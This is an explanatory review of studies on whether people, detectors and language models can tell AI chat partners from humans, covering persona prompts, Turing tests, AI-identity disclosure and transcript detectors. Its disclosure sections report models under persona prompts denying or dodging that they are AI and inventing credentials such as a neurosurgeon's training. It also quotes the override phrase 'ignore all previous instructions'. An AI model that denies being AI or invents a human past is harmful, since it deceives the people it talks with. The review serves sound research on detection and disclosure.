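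A real person can also seem to know too much by using a chatbot. In another part of their study, Gressel and colleagues paid 41 people to play the salesman or the scammer. The researchers concluded that 20 of the 41 were using language models, partly because they replied fluently in languages such as Hmong and Zulu. An expert answer within seconds, in a language that few people speak, is strong evidence that a model wrote the message, but a person may still have pasted it in.

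## How training and instructions hide the signatures from human judges

Most people who chat with a stranger online judge them by how they talk, rather than by asking them to count letters. A language model's way of talking depends on its training and instructions. A persona prompt can replace much of the usual chatbot manner with, for example, the slang of a shy teenager, and judges in live tests then often mistake the model for a person.

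### What instruction tuning removes and adds

A *base model*, one that hasn't had instruction tuning, may continue a chat transcript by writing both the next reply and the other person's answer, or it may wander off the subject. A judge could notice either behavior without asking a trick question, but instruction tuning largely eliminates both.

But tuning also makes a model's prose easier to recognise. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) had base and tuned versions of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, continue the opening of a text. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rated the base versions' continuations as much more likely to be human writing than the tuned versions', whether a person or an AI had written the opening. Training the tuned models further on ordinary web pages removed much of the difference, so tuning seems to suppress the ability to write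 like a person rather than destroy it.

People's writing varies more than tuned models' writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scored human and model texts from various genres on several scales of style, and a base (untuned) version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts most closely overall. Some of the texts from one tuned model had almost the same scores on two of the scales, although the human originals were spread out.

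Tuned models also echo their partner. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base models and their eight tuned versions with people replying to the same messages. All 16 models stayed closer than the people to the words and meaning of the message they were answering, and in every pair the tuned version was closer in meaning than the base one. If someone says their boiler bangs when the heating comes on, a model is more likely than a person to begin by restating that the boiler bangs. The tuned models' sentence structures also overlapped more with the previous message, but they overlapped more with unrelated messages too, so part of that effect comes from using common structures more often. People also echo each other, so someone in a single chat would have trouble telling whether their partner echoes more than a person would.

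The most obvious trait that training adds is a readiness to mention being an AI. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes disclaimers such as "I am just a language model" in the official versions of three open models. The researchers trained the models further to sound more human, then asked website visitors to compare the new replies with the official ones. The visitors judged the retrained model more human-like about 90% of the time for two of the models and 80% for the third. This shows that a deployer can train away much of an open model's assistant manner, but not that the new versions would pass as people, because both replies in each comparison came from models.

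### What a persona prompt and a scaffold change

A few lines of instructions can have a similar effect without any training. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o took five-minute Turing tests under several prompts. The minimal prompt told it only that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the other person that it was human. Another told it to be sarcastic and moody, and a third, called "TikTok", told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Fifty people who read samples of the transcripts judged GPT-4o to be human 30% of the time with the minimal prompt, 64% with the sarcastic one and 84% with TikTok. They judged real people to be human 73% of the time.

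The weights were the same throughout, so the prompts alone account for the rise from 30% to 84%. Readers who decided that a witness was a machine often mentioned a formal tone, too much politeness, perfect grammar, a lack of personality or trying too hard. Instruction tuning produces most of these traits, and a prompt can tell the model to avoid all of them.

The prompts also gave GPT-4o a name, a location, the current time and news from after its training. Software delayed each message according to its length.

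### Asking whether it is an AI

If the persona prompt for Danny the plumber doesn't mention the subject, asking directly whether he is human may work best. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this approach in *Disclosure By Design* (2026). They asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, and repeated every combination ten times. When the prompt described a helpful assistant, every model except EVI, from the voice AI company Hume, admitted to being an AI almost every time. EVI did so much less often.

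Other prompts gave the model a human identity, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, but didn't ask it to hide anything. With these, most of the models admitted to being an AI in less than 50% of replies. An order to stay in character lowered admissions further. With an order never to say it was an AI, every model admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of replies. Gausen and colleagues then began these prompts with a rule that the model must always disclose that it is an AI when asked. The models usually followed the order to deny it instead, and admissions stayed below 25%.

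Some of the other replies were evasive but not false. One model said the question was "kinda deep for me". Gausen and colleagues count such answers as failures to disclose. That is fair from the point of view of someone who wants to know, although that person might see a lie and a dodge differently.

Asking a conversation partner whether they are an AI takes little effort, and an admission settles the matter, but a denial provides little reassurance. Suppose that people always say they are human and that a model with a simple persona admits to being an AI 40% of the time. A denial or a dodge then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers an even chance that the partner is a model to 37.5%. If the prompt orders the model to deny being an AI, the ratio is at least 0.985, and the chance falls only to about 49.6%. A denial is therefore evidence mainly against a model whose deployer, through carelessness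 or honesty, did not tell it to deny being an AI.

The experiment had no conversation before the question, used only English, and tested models that are now old. GPT-4o was also more open by voice than in text, so the rates for typed chat may not apply to phone calls.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked 16 open models four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired it. Without a persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of their replies. When the prompt told them to act as an experienced neurosurgeon, financial adviser, business owner or musician, the figure fell to 36.2%, though nobody had told them to conceal being an AI. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

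The first question exposed the neurosurgeon in only 3.8% of conversations. The average over all four questions was 24.0%, so the last three averaged about 31%. Those three were about the model's reasoning, its limitations and how it could justify its judgements. Diep always asked the questions in the same order, so the rise could be due to their subject or to the length of the conversation. Still, a suspicious customer might learn more by asking Danny about the limits of what he knows than by asking where he trained.

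Small differences in the prompt had large effects. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Across the four professions, individual models' disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and Diep found that model size explained very little of this variation.

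### The three-party tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested how well such disguises work when the judge can compare the model with a real person. They released the first results as a preprint in 2025. The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges could send messages of up to 300 characters and had up to five minutes before giving a verdict and their reasons.

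All the language models had instructions to convince the judge they were human. Their prompts also contained the rules of the game, recent news, and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as how much the study paid or which psychology courses were running. Software delayed their replies. Some also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives win rates in percent from 1,023 games.

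| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The versions with and without it had the same news, the same kind of delay and the same goal, so the character itself must have made the difference. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Some judges had picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

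Jones and Bergen argue that it doesn't matter that the models needed such a prompt, because every machine needs instructions of some kind, and a model with none would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model. The argument seems right for anyone worried about fake accounts, since the people running them can write prompts too. But a win rate applies to a model with a particular prompt, so the 73% can't be used to predict how GPT-4.5 would do as Danny.

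The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so reversing all their verdicts would have identified it correctly 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 evidently differed from the human witnesses in ways the judges could see but misread. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched the model if told to act like introverted 19-year-olds and use slang.

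The students' result for Llama supports a weaker conclusion. Llama won 49 of 108 games, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it isn't significantly below half. But with so few games, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the students' true accuracy against Llama could have been as high as 64%.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the games, asking about the witness's day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had expected. (A game could count under several headings.)

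Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful to judges. Jones and Bergen point out that training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on their face. Judges did best when they said something odd, such as a string of random letters, or tried to override the prompt with a message like "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. In the tests of models playing car salesmen and scammers, messages meant to break the role worked less than a quarter of the time.

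The judges most often cited style (27%), such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Their verdicts tended to be right when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions or on something a witness didn't know. One judge noticed that a witness always asked a question back, and one explained a choice with "They didn't know something that any AI should know." A persona that is 19 and introverted doesn't specify what the model shouldn't know, and the models in character seem to have known more than their rivals did.

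Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, did no better than the rest. The students did better than the Prolific participants with almost every kind of question. They could draw on their knowledge of campus slang and the best places for lunch, which a stranger pretending to be a student might get wrong. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in more than two thirds of the games.

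### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Only GPT-5's win rate was significantly above half, and it barely reached significance.

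The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific to GPT-5's 59% could come from the change of model. Llama is a fairer comparison because the model, persona and website stayed the same. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute ones. The extra time may have helped the judges slightly, but with about 150 games in each experiment, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Judges were also more accurate against Llama in the five-minute games that ran longer, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages exchanged made no difference.

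### A persona that the model wrote

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish because it is a small language with less training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from formal written Finnish. They described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, to keep their own ideas of what sounds human out of it.

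GPT-5.2 wrote a prompt for a Finnish student or working adult who types quickly on a phone and claims to be human if asked. The prompt allowed the character to forget details, change their view a little, be unsure and dodge questions. It warned against lists, textbook structure, overly balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly, which together describe well the manner that instruction tuning produces. In UC San Diego's account of the American tests, Bergen doubted whether models could work out on their own what it takes to seem human. GPT-5.2 evidently could when given this as a separate task, though it may have learned the answer from published accounts of earlier tests.

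The 36 people who finished the experiment each acted as a judge and as a witness for someone else. A judge wrote a question, saw the two answers at the same moment, and said which one was human before asking the next. The model had to match the length of the human answer, so neither speed nor length could give it away. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen summarised the verdicts as

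identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when right and wrong ones balance. At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were unsure, a ratio of 0.03. The model had passed. But 33 firm verdicts are very few, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 35% to 68%. Judges with a moderate ability to spot GPT-5.2 could have produced it.

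The 178 verdicts on single questions are more informative about method. The researchers sorted them by what the judge had relied on.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
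| Consistency with what came before | 9 | −0.11 |

In 23 verdicts, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and unsure six times. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate how this cue misled judges with an exchange in which one judge asked what advice each witness would give to their 10-year-old self. The first witness said not to stress so much about what others think, and left out a comma. The second said to take up exercise earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first as human because of the missing comma and a colloquial verb.

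In this experiment, slang was a sign of the model. A person answering questions for a university study may write fairly carefully, while GPT-5.2 was instructed to write casually. A judge who knew this could have used slang to identify the model, but only until somebody changed the prompt.

Testing for the known weaknesses of language models had the best ratio, with seven more right verdicts than wrong ones out of 24. The p-value was .059, above the usual threshold of .05, although one of the paper's tables lists the result as significant. Looking for a personal life helped a little, and that result was significant, but judges who used this approach were less confident in their final verdicts. Checking consistency produced one more wrong verdict than right, but nine verdicts are too few to show whether it works. The categories are also rough, because the two researchers at first disagreed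 about 39% of the verdicts.

Expert judges may do better on their own subject. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model had the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. If plumbing is similar, another plumber would be a better judge of Danny than his customers.

### Signs that judges had little chance to see

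The conversations in these tests were too short to reveal whether a model in disguise still shows the signs that depend on memory. A typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, about four from each side, and a typical 15-minute one had 22. The Finnish games took much longer, but a typical judge asked only five questions. None of these conversations came close to filling a context window, and persona drift had little time to develop. No judge came back the next day to talk to the same witness, so the tests couldn't detect forgetting between conversations.

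Even a strong sign barely affects a win rate if few judges look for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain question makes 20% of models contradict themselves but only 2% of people, a likelihood ratio of 10. In a three-party game, only the model contradicts itself 19.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.98), and only the person does 1.6% of the time (0.8 × 0.02). In the other 78.8% of games, the judge has to guess and is right half the time. A judge who asks this question and treats a contradiction as the sign of a model is therefore right in 19.6% + 39.4% = 59% of games. If only one judge in 20 asks it and the others guess, overall accuracy rises from 50% to about 50.5%. That rise is too small to detect in an experiment with 150 games per model, which has a margin of error of about eight points.

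Roughly one in 20 Finnish verdicts relied on consistency. In the American games, checking what a witness remembered wasn't a common strategy.

The judges had no training and little chance to learn. Jones and Bergen didn't tell them after each round whether they had been right. They suggest that future tests try practice with feedback, rewards for accuracy and expert judges. The readers in *Judging the Judges* each saw 50 transcripts without feedback and didn't improve.

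That study also weakens the evidence that judges benefit much from choosing their questions. In the earlier comparison, live judges had beaten readers by 16 percentage points, but the two groups came from different populations. When Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same population, the live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, which isn't a significant difference. Choosing the questions seems to help judges little when they mostly make small talk.

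Some signs do disappear under instructions, as the fall in admissions from nearly 100% to under 1.5% shows, and better questioning won't bring those back. Nor has anyone shown that training would help judges much. People who claimed to know about language models did no better in the American tests, and technical questions in the Finnish one gave only a hint of an advantage. But these results are weak evidence of what a well-prepared judge could do, because people who claim to know about language models may not know which of the models' weaknesses survive a persona prompt.

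A more direct approach is to count how often models and people show each sign, regardless of what the judges decided. Jones and Bergen have published their transcripts, so researchers can use software to find differences that the judges missed. But eight messages give a witness few chances to forget anything, so a study of memory would need conversations of an hour or more. Judges could mention a bereavement and a parking space early on, then check at the end which of these each witness remembered. A prompt like GPT-5.2's would complicate the scoring, because a model that is allowed to forget might pretend to have forgotten either one, and most judges would probably take that as a sign of a person.

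## Software and language models as judges of transcripts

Human judges misinterpret the differences between real people and GPT-4.5 with a persona, but software might be able to use those differences to tell them apart. If so, a moderator who suspects that Danny is a language model could run his messages through it instead of relying on an impression.

### Two ways to judge a transcript

A *statistical detector* scores how closely a text's wording resembles typical model output. It can use a language model's next-token probabilities to calculate how probable any text is. A text whose words are consistently probable looks more like a model's.

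DetectGPT, an open-source detector, refines this by comparing a text x with slightly reworded versions x̃ that mean the same:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A model tends to produce wording to which it assigns a high probability, so rewording its text usually lowers that probability, and by more than rewording a person's text does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's message has a log-probability of −40 and its rewordings average −46, while a person's message has −52 and its rewordings average −53. The first message's larger drop, 6 compared with 1, suggests that a model wrote it.

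A language model can also act as the judge when it is given the transcript and asked to decide who is human. It can consider meaning and behaviour, such as whether an answer fits the question or whether a supposed student talks like one.

### The same conversations, judged again

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. They dropped very short dialogues, leaving 557 pairs, and the judge had to say which witness in each pair was human.

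GPTZero was the most accurate, scoring 89.4% when given only the witnesses' messages and 86.2% when the questioner's messages were included. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the people who had held the conversations were right 54.6% of the time. The programs' lead is more impressive because the human judges had also chosen the questions.

Many other programs failed. DetectGPT scored 46.3%, perhaps because it used a small, old model to calculate the probabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at most 47.0%. GPT-3.5 scored only 39.9%, which means it usually mistook the machine for the human. Rathi and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate than live human judges. More reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 63.2% to 58.4%.

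The persona had a large effect on both people and language models. The table gives the percentage of pairs they judged correctly.

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| People, live | 68.5 | 39.9 |

GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. The persona prompt told the model never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes, and to keep most replies under five words. These instructions remove much of what readers associate with a chatbot, but evidently leave other patterns in the wording that GPTZero can detect.

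GPTZero identified ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, in only 59.0% of pairs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA uses simple rules to turn a user's words back into questions, so its behaviour is obviously mechanical, but its wording doesn't resemble a language model's. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's score works out at 93%. That is reassuring for anyone trying to detect today's language models, though GPTZero could have the same trouble with a new kind of model.

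Accuracy didn't rise steadily with dialogue length. Across groups of dialogues of different lengths, it ranged from 79% to 100% for GPTZero and from 59% to 86% for Opus 4.6. The groups with the longest dialogues contained few examples, and every game ended within five minutes, so the result doesn't show whether an hour of conversation would help.

The best judges were also newer than the models they judged. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on output from GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1, and Hager and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the judges' success. A detector could do worse against a model released after the detector was trained.

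### Why two transcripts are easier than one

GPTZero's accuracy was 89.4% when it judged dialogues in pairs, but 77.4% when it labeled each dialogue separately. Moderators usually face the second task, because they have one suspicious account and no matching person to compare it with.

A standard result from the psychology of perception predicts a gap of about this size. Suppose that a detector's scores for human and machine dialogues form two bell curves of equal width, and that d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. With the best cut-off, and Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracies are

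one dialogue: Φ(d′/2)
a pair: Φ(d′/√2)

GPTZero's accuracy of 77.4% on single dialogues gives a d′ of about 1.5, which predicts 85.6% on pairs. Most of its improvement on pairs therefore comes from having two dialogues to compare. By the same formulas, Opus 4.6's 77.9% on pairs corresponds to about 71% on single dialogues.

If GPTZero is wrong equally often about people and models, a "machine" label on one dialogue has a likelihood ratio of 0.774/0.226, or 3.4. On a site where one account in a hundred is a model, that label raises the probability that an account is a model from 1% to only about 3%, so a moderator who banned every flagged account would mostly ban people.

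### Differences that readers miss

When people fail to spot a machine, its text may not differ from a human's in any way they could use, or they may be looking for the wrong difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguished between these explanations using more than 3,800 human judges. People and GPT models had answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstanding. Judges saw pairs of answers about the same story, one from a person and one from a model, and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's.

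The researchers also trained a simple classifier on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers therefore still differed from people's, but human judges had more trouble detecting the difference. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they looked for the AI, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human.

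GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks. It correctly associated dense punctuation and repetition with the AI and typing errors with the person. GPT-4 had tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked for the AI's or the human's. Length was the best clue to GPT-4's own answers, and the longer one was the right choice when it was asked for the AI's. When it was asked for the human's, it scored −1.11, well below chance.

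GPT-5 did well here at judging answers from models of its own generation, so a judge doesn't have to be newer than the writer. But the reasons it gave only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, while people's reasons matched theirs better. A moderator therefore has reason to be cautious about GPT-5's explanation even when its verdict is right.

A judge's reasons can also help models pass as human. *HAL* (2026) asked a language model to judge the same 557 games and explain its choices, then used the resulting 2,735 statements to look for traits that would make models seem more human. Hager and colleagues kept their detailed analysis of the judges' errors private, partly so that developers wouldn't tune systems to the benchmark.

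### Models as live examiners

Models have done much worse in some live tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and models together in anonymous chat rooms of four. After three minutes, every participant had to say which of the others were human. The 17 people scored 72.1% and the models 46.9%.

The paper is unclear about what those scores mean. It states that an answer counted only if it named exactly the right set of humans, in which case guessing would score 12.5%. But it also reports accuracy against each model, along with other figures that make more sense for verdicts on individual participants. If the scores are for individual verdicts, guessing would score 50%, and the models showed no ability to tell humans from machines. On this reading, people labelled 66% of humans as human, and the published figures imply that they also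 labelled about 25% of machines as human.

The machines were easy to identify in some respects. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged 5.3 words, and they sent about 3.5 times as many. The examiners were also small open models, with 7 to 20 billion weights. Small models did badly on Inverse Turing Bench too, so TuringHotel is poor evidence of what the leading models could do in a live chat.

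Larger models rarely recognised AI partners in a Paris Cité University study, which was published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* and received press coverage in October 2026. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that models including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each asked an unknown partner up to ten questions and then gave a probability that the partner was human. According to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

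Müller describes the result as three successes in 238 tests, but that total includes conversations with people. Twenty people meeting seven judges would account for 140 tests, leaving 98 with an AI partner. In half of those, the partner had only a brief instruction to seem human, and the judges caught three of 49 (6.1%). In the other half, the prompt also asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers, and occasional small mistakes, and the judges caught none.

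The judges rated their AI partners as slightly more likely to be human than the real people, with average probabilities of 88% and 78%. They were too ready to answer "human". They asked most often about feelings and memories, and usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or emotions seemed, but a model with a good persona prompt can make both seem authentic. When they correctly identified an AI, the main clue was the uniform structure of its answers.

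A habit of answering "human" can affect a judge's score when it has a single partner, but not when it has a pair, because it then has to call one of them a machine. This probably explains part of the gap between the Paris result and Inverse Turing Bench. The judges' age probably explains some of the rest, since the Paris models date from 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1, from the same year, scored only about 60% even on pairs. Nobody has tested Opus 4.6 on the same witnesses in all three ways: live, from one transcript and from a pair.

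### Voices

A voice recording gives the judge more information than a transcript. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They also included conversations between people, and scripted ones read aloud by speech software. People judging single recordings correctly distinguished humans from machines 72.8% of the time. Nine off-the-shelf AI models averaged 45.3%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.8%.

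The models' average looks worse than chance because about two thirds of the test recordings contained a machine, and several models nearly always answered "human". GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of the live machines and 1% of the scripted ones. With human and machine recordings weighted equally, the nine models' average rises to 49%, roughly chance, and people's score hardly changes, at 72%.

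Listeners took the nine speech systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. In ratings of the recordings, the systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said, at least within a minute. They scored worse on rhythm, emotion, and small sounds such as "um" and breathing, and they agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. Danny could therefore pass as human in text but fail on the phone, even if he forgot nothing.

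### What training adds

General-purpose models can learn to distinguish humans from machines. Li and colleagues trained an open model to rate recordings on 18 traits, then used those ratings to decide between human and machine. It was 96.1% accurate and identified 93.1% of the scripted recordings, even though its training had included none. On the 557 text pairs, a small language model trained on labelled examples scored 78.5%, about the same as Opus 4.6 without such training. A program that only compared word frequencies scored 47.0%, so the useful patterns involved more than how often particular words appeared.

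The largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests covered conversation, image captions, word association and three visual tasks. People labelled machine conversations as machine-made only 47% of the time, and even simple AI judges did better.

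Most of those AI judges were classifiers trained on labelled human and machine responses, while the people had no training. In one follow-up, the researchers gave people feedback and limited a classifier to as many examples as the people had seen. People then did better at judging answers about colour, but the classifier stayed ahead on two other visual tasks. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show whether feedback would help people judge conversations.

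Most judges in this study also saw a single response or a fixed exchange. In a smaller live test, people questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo and told them apart every time. They did not always succeed when the model was Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Being able to ask questions evidently doesn't ensure that people can identify a better or less restrained model.

### Telling one model from another

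A moderator who suspects that a participant is a language model may want to know which one it is. Asking it is unreliable, because models sometimes name the wrong maker. Another model might recognise it from its answers. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models from five families. A model read an answer, such as a mathematical solution, a summary or an opinion on a moral question, and chose from a list the family of the model that wrote it.

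The models seemed best at recognising their own families, often with over 90% accuracy. But a model that always names its own family gets 100% on that family's answers. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of "GPT" verdicts that are correct, and R is the share of GPT answers that the judge finds. On mathematics, GPT models scored an F1 of 0.37 for their own family. If all nine models supplied equally many answers and two of them were GPT models, a judge that always said "GPT" would have P = 2/9 and R = 1, for an F1 of 0.36. On this task, the apparent self-recognition may be little more than a tendency to name the judge's own family.

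The evidence that familiarity helps is better. The models identified 33.8% of answers from models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of answers from models released later. This supports the suspicion that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 benefited from judging older models.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, avoided the problem of a judge that always names itself. In their test, a model B talks with an unknown partner, which is another copy of B half the time and a model A imitating B the other half. A passes if

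P(B answers correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small allowance. A judge that always answers "another copy of me" gets 50%. Across nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged correctly 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. The other six scored between 45% and 58%. GPT-5.4 was a weak judge, at 55%, but the best imitator, and fooled the other models 91% of the time.

More conversation helped good judges in this study. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Opus judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. The judges chose their own questions, so extra turns let them follow up, whereas a longer transcript only contains more of someone else's questions. Of the conversations with a question the researchers could classify, 88.5% included one about style or identity, and 62.6% included one about mathematics, logic, science or facts. Human judges in Turing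 tests ask far fewer questions on those subjects.

An imitator can also prepare by talking to the model it will imitate. In one set of trials, Gemini fooled Opus every time after exchanging a single message with a real copy of Opus. But practice made some imitations worse, including Gemini's of Mistral Large. Mitropolsky and colleagues suspect that the imitator copied quirks from the one conversation it had seen and exaggerated them.
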